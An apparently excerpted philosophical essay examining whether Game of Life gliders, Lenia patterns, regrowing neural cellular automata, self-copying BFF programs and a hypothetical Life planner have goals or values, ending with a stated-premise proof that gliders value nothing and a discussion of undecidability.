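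These patterns can still respond to damage and recover, which a glider can't. When Hamon and colleagues cut a piece out of one, it changed direction because of the damage. After hitting an obstacle, a pattern is deformed for a while and then regrows its shape as it moves on. This gives it time to compensate, which Barandiaran and colleagues require for regulation. If survival is the goal, these patterns pass the behavioural test for many disturbances.

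The patterns have no destination, however. The rule is the same at every point of the grid, so nothing in a pattern could favour the target position from step 2, which only the search used. The patterns also fail the adaptation test, since the same deformation always produces the same response, even if that response is now fatal. But when Hamon and colleagues removed the obstacles from the search, it produced patterns that moved faster but survived obstacles much less often. The search therefore responded to a change in consequences, although the patterns don't. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found that training can be an agent when the resulting policy isn't.

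Matter in Lenia can appear from nothing, so a pattern never has to obtain any. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that conserves the total amount. According to Hamon and colleagues, several kinds of pattern can share a grid there and compete for matter. A pattern in this version can therefore run short of something it needs, which can't happen to a glider on an empty grid.

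### A picture that grows back

A neural cellular automaton uses a small neural network as its rule. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) trained such automata to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three are its colour, one measures how alive it is, and the other twelve have no fixed meaning. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000 parameters. The network takes the numbers of a cell and its eight neighbours and calculates how the cell's numbers should change. During training, the automaton runs for a while, a program compares its colours with the target picture, and gradient descent adjusts the network.

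At first, only some of the trained pictures were stable. Others died out or kept growing. Mordvintsev and colleagues then started later runs from the final states of earlier ones, so the network also had to correct unfinished or misshapen pictures. When they cut away half of a fully grown lizard, or a square from its middle, it largely grew back, though they had never deliberately damaged it in training. Other pictures recovered less well. Once they erased random circles during training, regrowth became more reliable, even after rectangular cuts.

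The lizard recovers from damage to itself, which the definition of robustness for Life doesn't cover. It's less clear whose target the lizard shape is.

During training, the target is a picture in the program that calculates the error. That program stops when training ends, but the lizard still grows back, so something in the automaton must now be responsible. The only candidate that lasts through severe damage is the network, which is the rule of the lizard's world. In Life, we get a different pattern by changing the cells and leaving the rule alone. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) similarly describes the self-reproducing automata of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton as having a fairly simple, general rule, with the machinery for building copies in the layout of the pattern. But to get a butterfly instead of a lizard, we have to retrain the network. On this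 view, the target is part of the rule rather than part of the lizard.

Mordvintsev and colleagues prefer to compare the network to a genome, which every cell of an animal carries. They imagine building the automaton from tiny computers, one per cell, each with about 10 kilobytes of memory for the network and its control code. The lizard would then contain its own target, roughly as a salamander contains the DNA it needs to regrow a leg. The software gives this comparison some support, because it resets any cell that isn't next to a mature living cell to zero, so the network has an effect only in and around the lizard. Both views predict the same regrowth but differ over whether the network is part of the lizard, which is a version of the question of where a glider ends.

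Either way, the lizard doesn't adapt to consequences. If having a tail started to attract something that destroyed lizards, it would still regrow its tail. This isn't strong evidence that it has no goals, since a salamander presumably doesn't decide whether to regrow a leg either. The pictures that never stopped growing are a bigger problem. They failed by the standard of the people who trained them. But if a picture's target is whatever its network produces, they didn't fail at anything, which is the same problem as with Bedau's thermostat that is stuck at 35 degrees.

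### Programs that copy themselves

In both of these cases, researchers chose a target and trained towards it. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments without a target. Each experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. Each string is a program in a minimal language called BFF, in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins strings in random pairs and runs each pair as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself. It then separates the two halves and returns them to the soup. It doesn't score or select strings.

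Sometimes a string appears that copies itself over its partner. In 40% of 1,000 runs, such replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped the runs after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, so the random starting strings rarely included a successful one. Even when they added a handwritten replicator at the start, it took over in only 22% of these short runs, partly because a lone replicator may be overwritten before it can copy itself if it comes second in its pair. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicator appeared after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long.

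They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two of them later took part in a study that disagrees. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a detector that recognizes a replicator directly, by running it next to random noise several times in a row and checking that the copies still work. They could therefore detect the first replicator in a soup even if it soon died out. These are the average numbers of programs they had to test before finding one:

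| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| Same, but with the byte 64 treated as an instruction | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because the strings are 64 bytes long, so it can point a copying instruction at the matching place in the partner. Drawing whole new strings changes far more than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried changing only one byte in 200 at a time. With the last of these distributions, they still needed only 1.9 million programs. The comparison isn't completely fair, since people who knew the language designed the better distributions, but it does show that interaction isn't an especially good way to find a first replicator. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread.

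On the selected-effects view, something has a function only if it has a history of selection. The first replicator arises by chance and has no such history, so it has no more of a function than a glider that forms from debris. Its distant descendants exist because earlier strings copied themselves, so their copying code does have a function.

Less obvious features can acquire functions too. In another experiment, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a version of the language Forth and one long tape instead of separate strings. Replicators often appeared with a long stretch of otherwise useless code in front of the copying code. The computer started running at random places on the tape, and starting in the middle of the copying code usually caused an error. The extra code made such errors less likely, which is probably why it spread.

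A replicator is robust in that it can copy itself next to almost any partner, but it would go on copying itself even if this began to destroy its descendants. A population of replicators can change more than any of its members. In one BFF run, zeros spread through the soup after the first replicator appeared, and that replicator couldn't cope with them. A new family of replicators later took over. No program in the soup changed its behaviour because of what that behaviour would lead to, although the change in the population resembles adapting to consequences. Like hearts, the programs seem to have functions but no preferences.

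### A planner built in Life

Since Life is universal, some vast pattern in it runs a planning program. Suppose this program controls a glider gun and has to get a glider to one of four distant sites. Two bits of memory specify which one. The program has a map of the routes to each site, which it updates when incoming gliders carry new information. It works out what would happen to a glider on each route, then fires along one that reaches the specified site.

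This pattern passes the structural tests that the glider fails. If we put an eater on its usual route and send it a signal that the eater is there, it picks another route. If we also signal that the gun is broken, no route leads to the site any more, so the eater stops affecting its decision. The adaptation test requires this of a system that acts for the sake of consequences. We can also change the pattern's goal by changing two bits, without altering the rest of the machinery. The whole grid still has only one possible next state, but the program compares several routes before it fires, as a chess program compares moves.

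No glider inside the computer passes any of these tests. A glider that carries a bit between logic gates moves just as it would on an empty grid, and it would move the same way if the program had the opposite goal. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that the gliders have goals because the whole pattern does, or that the whole has no goals because none of its parts do, since a person can want lunch even though no single neuron does.

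It is also unclear what counts as "the whole." The same computer in Life could run two planning programs in turn, one that sends gliders to a site and one that keeps them away from it. If we erased both programs, nearly all the cells would stay as they were, but nothing left would have a goal. So the goal seems to belong to the running program rather than to the collection of cells. How the program works also matters, because a stored table of answers, like the one in Block's conversation machine, could send the same gliders without comparing any routes.

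The planner does badly on robustness. One stray glider could break a logic gate, and a wall of eaters would stop only gliders that arrive in the right way. To find out what is coming, the planner would have to send out gliders and wait for some kind of echo. Some common spaceships move twice as fast as gliders, so one could arrive before the echo does. Nobody has shown whether a large computer could survive for long in a crowded Life grid.

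### Is agency a matter of degree?

One response to these cases is that agency comes in degrees, and that the glider has very little of it. If there were a single scale, we might expect a system that does better on one test to do better on the others too. It doesn't work out that way:

| System | Recovers from disturbances | Responds to changed consequences | Has a target we can swap |
|---|---|---|---|
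| Glider | No, and it rarely survives them | No | No |
| Lenia pattern | From most obstacles tried | No, but the search does | No |
| Regrowing lizard | From many kinds of damage | No, but the training does | Only by changing the rule |
| Self-copying program | Copies itself beside most partners | No, but the population may | No |
| Planner in Life | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The Lenia pattern does better than the planner in the first column and worse in the other two. Someone who wants to rank them has to decide how much each column counts. Each column is still plausibly a matter of degree, since a pattern can survive more or fewer kinds of obstacle and a planner can take more or fewer consequences into account.

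The biologist Michael Levin is a prominent defender of the graded view. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) argue that there is no sharp line between things with and without intelligence, because minds evolved through many intermediate forms and engineers can now combine living and artificial parts in almost any proportion. By their minimal definition, a system has a goal if it has some ability to reach a particular state despite obstacles. To look for the simplest cases, they studied computer programs that sort lists of numbers.

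A sorting program normally controls the whole list, but Zhang and colleagues had each number, which they call a cell, follow its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. They then "froze" some cells, which could no longer start a swap. Lists of 100 cells averaged no errors with one frozen cell and 2.64 with three. When the other cells couldn't move the frozen ones either, lists with three frozen cells averaged 5.37 errors. In all these cases, the lists had fewer errors than ones sorted in the usual way with the same kinds of damage.

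Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists show "delayed gratification": they become less sorted for a while and then more sorted than before. Their measure of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three, so the backtracking wasn't just random. They find this remarkable because nothing in the rules checks whether the list as a whole is getting more sorted.

The obvious criticism is that this gives ordinary dynamics a psychological name. A list of four numbers shows why. Zhang and colleagues count how many numbers are out of order with the number just before them. We can also count all the pairs that are in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours:

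```
list        neighbours out of order    all pairs out of order
2 4 1 3              1                          3
2 1 4 3              2                          2
2 1 3 4              1                          1
1 2 3 4              0                          0
```

The list gets worse before it gets better by the first count, but improves at every step by the second. The second count improves at every step for any list under bubble sort, with or without frozen cells, because the rule only swaps neighbours that are out of order, and each swap corrects that pair without changing the order of any other. Whether the list delays gratification therefore depends on how we measure its distance from the goal.

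Zhang and colleagues also found that when some cells follow one sorting rule and some follow another, cells with the same rule tend to gather together partway through the sort, though no cell can detect which rule another is following. When they mixed bubble sort with selection sort, the share of neighbours following the same rule peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where both groups had identical rules. They suggest that this happens because selection sort needs fewer swaps, so its cells reach their places first. A further experiment with repeated numbers supported this explanation. They also say that emergent behaviours like this can "aim for a specific parameter value", but this adds nothing to the explanation.

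The vocabulary may still have helped the researchers think of the experiments. People have studied sorting programs for decades, but apparently few had thought to freeze some of the cells or mix the rules. Lenia research benefits similarly from words like "sense" and "decision". Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analyses are subjective and that future work should apply more formal definitions of agency. But the vocabulary's usefulness in finding new behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour involves goals.

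The minimal definition is also far too broad. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards, one kind of mixture settled at about 42.5% sorted. If such lists reliably returned to that level after disturbances, the definition would make 42.5% their goal, though no cell's rule involves that number. A marble in a bowl also has a goal by this definition, as does a block in Life, which can replace a lost cell. A glider can't replace a lost cell, at least in the phase worked through earlier, so the definition would rank a motionless block above a glider.

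## What it would take to prove that gliders lack values

The participant who brought gliders into the alignment discussion thought that if they have no coherent values, we should be able to prove it. But a statement can be true without having a proof. A proof about gliders would also need a premise that connects cells to values, because the rule of Life covers only live and dead cells.

A proof would need a definition of valuing something, a class C of things that might be valued, and an argument that rules out everything in C:

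```
x has values      means   for some v in C, x values v
x has no values   means   for every v in C, x does not value v
```

One example would prove that x has values. A proof that it has none must cover the whole class, which may be infinite.

Mathematicians have already proved absences of this kind in Life. An orphan is a finite pattern with no predecessor, so it can't appear on the grid unless someone puts it there at the start. To prove that a pattern is an orphan, we have to exclude every possible predecessor, whereas a single predecessor, which anyone can check by applying the rule once, proves that it isn't. For a pattern of 11 by 11 cells, there are 2^169 candidates, because the cells just outside the pattern matter too. Nobody could list them all, but Beer (2022) has catalogued the known orphans up to that size. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages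 in the Game of Life*, prove that recognizing orphans is coNP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a quick way to verify every orphan.

The class of candidates we search also matters. Salo and Törmä found a grid that repeats every 6,210 cells in one direction and every 37,800 in the other, but whose predecessors never repeat. Someone who searched only repeating grids would wrongly conclude that it had no predecessor. We could make the same mistake with values by leaving one off the list of candidates. Orseau and colleagues, for example, tested for four goals, and avoiding walls wasn't one of them.

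### What different definitions let us prove

Under some definitions, everything has values. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical account of when we can interpret a system as having something like beliefs and desires. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that the systems we can specify uniquely in this way are exactly the deterministic ones. A glider is deterministic, so if having values just means fitting some description of this kind, we can prove that gliders have values, and that pebbles do too.

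One remedy is to limit which interpretations count. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* does this for a similar problem about computation. To say that a physical system computes something, we need an encoder that turns the input into a state of the system and a decoder that turns a later state into the answer. An unrestricted decoder could compute the answer itself, and we would wrongly credit the system. The paper therefore requires the encoder and decoder to be simpler than the computation. The utility function built from Beer's tables seems to have the same problem, because it fits the glider only by copying the glider's behaviour.

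We could require the description of a goal to be shorter than the behaviour it explains. There are finitely many shorter descriptions, so we can check them all if we set a time limit for running each one. The result would still depend on the language we write them in. Kenton and colleagues point out another problem with this kind of definition. If a system makes just one choice between left and right, its behaviour already has a very short description, and no goal will shorten it. A mouse choosing between two squares would fail the test for the same reason as a glider, even if it wanted the cheese.

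Another approach is to test one candidate at a time. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses partially observable Markov decision processes, which are formal tasks with hidden states, observations, actions and rewards. We can in principle check whether a given system acts optimally in one of these tasks, based on beliefs that it updates correctly. We could test a glider on each task in a finite list, but would need a general argument if the list were infinite. We would also have to exclude tasks in which every action earns the same reward, since any action is optimal in those.

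Definitions that give a score are less suited to proving absence. A Bayesian posterior can assign a very low probability to a glider having a goal, but that probability is zero only if the goal's prior probability was zero or the goal is incompatible with what the glider did. To conclude from a low score that a glider has no values, we need a further premise about how low the score must be.

The most promising kind of premise is a necessary condition for having values. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* uses a necessary condition for self-replication to prove that a certain one-dimensional cellular automaton contains no non-trivial self-replication, even though it can carry out any computation. The condition, which is not a full definition, is that a bounded pattern must keep changing for at least two steps and give rise to any number of copies that do the same. The automaton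 has moving heads, like those of a Turing machine, which mark the cells they leave with arrows. A head stops if it meets another head or enters a cell that another has marked. The heads therefore can't pass information to one another, and the paper proves that this prevents any pattern from meeting the condition.

A proof about gliders could work the same way. We would only need to identify something that all values require and show that gliders lack it. We could do this without a complete theory of values.

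### Checking every context

Some definitions depend on what a glider does in each context. There are infinitely many contexts, but only finitely many differences between them can matter within a limited time. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, reports that Conway called Life's speed limit of one cell per generation the "speed of light". To know what is in a three-by-three box one generation from now, we therefore need only the box and a border one cell wide. Each further generation adds another border, so T generations require (3 + 2T)² cells:

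| Generations | Square that matters | Cells outside the box | Possible contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 by 5 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 7 by 7 | 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 3 | 9 by 9 | 72 | about 4.7 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 11 by 11 | 112 | about 5.2 × 10^33 |

Over a glider's full cycle of four generations, the contents of a box that moves with it depend on 121 cells, 112 of which lie outside the box's starting position. So there are 2^112 contexts to check. That number is finite, but a computer that checked a billion contexts per second would need about 160 million billion years.

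The numbers are higher still if we want to know whether the glider's dead border has survived. Beer calculates in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) that 4l² + 20l surrounding cells matter over l generations, which is 24 cells for one generation and 144 for four. He considers an exhaustive test over several generations impractical.

We can avoid most of this work by taking one generation at a time. After one generation, the glider is either gone or in one of its sixteen states, and Beer's tables give the response of each state to any surroundings it meets next. Two shapes with 2^24 surroundings each make 33,554,432 short runs in total, and these cover histories of any length. The shortcut works because we only need to follow the glider, not any debris that might end up in the box after it is gone.

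For example, we can prove that no glider ever reverses direction in two consecutive generations. Beer's results show that only a wedge can reverse and that reversing turns it into a rocket. A rocket must become a wedge again before it can reverse, which takes at least one more generation. This holds in every context, although nobody has run them all.

The tables also include sequences of surroundings that the rule of Life could never produce, because Beer treats each generation's surroundings as if someone could set them freely. If something never happens in any sequence in the tables, it never happens in the possible ones. But we may fail to prove some real absences because the tables include impossible sequences in which the thing does happen. The tables allow 208 paths over five generations from a given wedge, counting surroundings with the same effect as one. When Beer set only the 24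 nearest cells and then applied the rule, gliders completed just five of these paths.

Sampling can only show that a path is possible, so the other 203 may still occur. Beer also sampled larger surroundings, with two rings of cells instead of one. In one case the glider skipped a phase, reversed, carried on normally for a generation, skipped a phase twice more and then fell apart.

Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, derives every possible life of a glider in sufficiently small universes. *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) explains that we can always determine whether Life halts in a finite world, because there are finitely many states and we can run the rule until one repeats. This may take a very long time, since even a ten-by-ten grid has more than 10^30 states.

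### A proof with its premises stated

None of these checks uses the concept of values, so we still need to define it. We can turn Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test into a necessary condition for valuing an outcome.

Suppose we put a system through many trials, as with the mouse on the ice. Its *policy* in a trial is its response to every sequence of surroundings that it might meet during that trial. The proof then has four premises:

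1. Definition: a system values an outcome only if some change in how its behaviour affects that outcome would, after enough trials, change its policy.
2. Boundary: the glider consists of its five live cells and the 17 dead cells that touch them, and doesn't include whoever placed it or whatever produced it.
3. Memory: each trial starts with the glider in the same phase and with the same heading, and therefore in exactly the same state.
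4. Locality: the next state of any cell depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours, by a rule that never changes.

Suppose we choose any outcome and make any change to how the glider's behaviour affects it. By Boundary and Memory, the glider starts each trial with the same 22 cells, before and after the change. By Locality, those cells and the surroundings determine what the glider does in the first generation, so it responds to any given surroundings as it did before the change. It is then in the same state as before, so the same reasoning applies to every later generation. Its policy therefore stays the same, however many trials we run. By Definition, it doesn't value the outcome. Since we assumed nothing about the outcome, the glider doesn't value any outcome.

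Locality is part of the rule of Life, so nobody can reasonably dispute it. But where to draw the system's boundary is a choice, and someone who includes the engineer will get a different result.

A glider can store nothing beyond its phase and heading, whereas a mouse's brain can differ between trials even if the mouse starts each one in the same square. Relying on this difference in memory may look like a trick, since a person would also keep making the same choices if we erased their memory after every trial, but we don't have to erase anything from a glider.

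An engineer might seem able to get round the proof by warning the glider whenever an eater is on its path. Beer found arrangements that reverse a wedge and let it travel on indefinitely. The engineer can use one of these as the warning and leave the surroundings empty when the path is clear, so that the glider turns back exactly when an eater is ahead.

If the engineer swaps the two signals, the glider turns back when the path is clear and runs into the eater when there is one. It will do the same in every later trial, whereas a mouse that kept missing the cheese would probably learn the new code. The glider succeeded under the first code because the engineer knew how it would respond and chose her signals accordingly.

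The proof covers only values that a system can act on. It leaves open whether a collision is bad for a glider and whether a glider has experiences. Anyone who thinks that preferences require a choice between options can give a shorter proof, since a glider never has more than one option. Neither proof establishes that an aligned AI would be indifferent to gliders, the first possibility in the 2022 comment. That would require a further premise about the AI, such as that it disregards anything without values.

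### Patterns that might build something with values

It is much harder to prove that a whole grid will never contain anything with values. According to LifeWiki's *Universal computer*, Conway proved in 1982 that Life has both a universal computer and a universal constructor, which can build other patterns from instructions. Let M be a Turing machine, and let V be a pattern that has values by whatever definition we have chosen, perhaps a planner like the one in the previous section. We can then design a starting pattern G(M) that simulates M, and that builds V if M halts and not otherwise. So

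```
G(M) will at some time contain something with values   exactly when   M halts
```

No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether anything with values will ever appear. If one could, we could apply it to G(M) to find out whether any machine M halts, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every machine. *Emergence Explained* uses the same kind of argument to show that no algorithm can determine, for every run of Life, whether it will settle into a stable or repeating state. *Playing Games with Algorithms* discusses the related question of whether all the live cells will eventually die. That question is undecidable on an unbounded grid, but on a finite grid an algorithm can always answer it, though perhaps very slowly.

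The argument makes two assumptions about values. The first is that the constructor can build V. Some patterns can't be built. *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) presents a stable pattern containing a part whose only predecessor is itself, so that part can never appear unless it is there from the start. The argument therefore needs an arrangement of cells that has values and that gliders or other patterns can assemble. It seems likely that a planner made of standard components could be assembled this way.

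The second assumption is that G(M) contains nothing with values while M is running. This could be false if M runs a planning program, so we can restrict M to machines that each try whole numbers in one polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and halt if they find a solution. Hardly anyone would say that doing this amounts to having values. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. The halting problem is therefore undecidable even for these machines.

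The argument so far concerns algorithms, but it also limits what can be proved. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) distinguishes an undecidable problem, which no algorithm can solve for every input, from an undecidable statement, which a particular formal system can neither prove nor disprove. Take a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one by one. Suppose it could prove that G(M) never contains anything with values whenever that is true. We could then settle every case by running M and searching through the proofs at the same time, since either M would halt or we would find a proof that V never appears. But no algorithm can settle every case, so for some machine M, G(M) never contains anything with values and the system can't prove it. A stronger system might prove that statement, but it would leave others of the same kind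 unproven.

The claim "if a pattern in Life has no values, we can prove it" is therefore false in general, at least if we include what the pattern will later turn into. The objector in 2022 was right that having no values is different from provably having none, although the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem wasn't the reason.

We can still prove something about a single glider, because an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. For example, no algorithm can determine for every equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but 2x = 2y + 1 has none, because the left side is even and the right side is odd. This argument rules out infinitely many candidates at once. A lone glider on an empty grid is just as easy. After four generations it is the same pattern one cell further along, and this cycle repeats forever, so the grid will never contain anything else. On a grid with other patterns,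 a glider might set off a machine that eventually builds a planner, but the values would then belong to the planner.

However, a poorly chosen definition can bring the difficulty back. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, for example, defines robustness in terms of what the grid eventually reaches. Suppose the set of contexts has one member, a grid with a machine that starts running M when the glider arrives and builds V if M halts. If the target is a grid containing V, the glider is robust exactly when M halts. For some choices of M, the glider is not robust, but our formal system can't prove that it isn't. The proof with four premises avoids this difficulty because it only follows how the glider changes from one generation to the next, not everything that happens afterwards.

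### Whether the proof only restates its definition

A sceptic could object that the proof is about the word "values" and not about gliders. Our first premise defines valuing in a way that requires learning, and gliders can't learn, so it follows that they value nothing. Someone who defined having values as maintaining oneself could prove with equal rigour that gliders have them.

The sceptic is right that the proof can't show its own definition is correct. But some definitions are better than others, and we can test one on cases where we are already confident of the answer. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* uses this kind of test. Red dye spreads through water, but nobody would call it a self-replicating organism, so a definition that included it would be wrong. A necessary condition that excluded von Neumann's self-copying machine or Langton's loops would also be wrong. These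 checks come before the condition is applied to anything new.

We can test the definition of valuing by asking whether the same proof would work for other things:

| Case | Does the proof carry over? | Is that the right result? |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | No, because memories carry over between trials | Yes |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat without its designers | Yes, if nobody changes the setting | Probably |
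| Planner in Life | No, if it keeps its updated map between trials | Yes |
| Flatworm | Only if it can't learn from the trials | Unclear |
| Person who can no longer form memories | Yes, at least roughly | No |

The last row is a counterexample to the first premise. Someone who can't form new memories may never adapt to a change between trials, but still prefers some things to others. We could instead require that a system have been able to adapt at some time in its existence. The person passes this test because they could learn before they lost their memory, and the glider still fails because it never could. But an animal might conceivably be born with fixed preferences and no ability to learn. If we think it would still value things, we have to revise the definition again and check whether the proof still holds.

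Worms are less useful for testing a definition because people disagree about them, as they did in the 2022 exchange. Experimenters can find out whether a flatworm learns from repeated trials, but whether learning is what matters is a separate issue. If a definition does well on humans, rocks and thermostats, we have some reason to trust what it implies about worms.

Clear cases may not be enough to settle the definition, though, since definitions that agree about them may still disagree about gliders. If every definition that handled the clear cases implied that gliders have no values, that conclusion would hold whichever one we chose. If some implied that gliders do have values, we could prove that gliders lack values in one sense and have them in another, and we would need a reason beyond the clear cases to prefer one definition.
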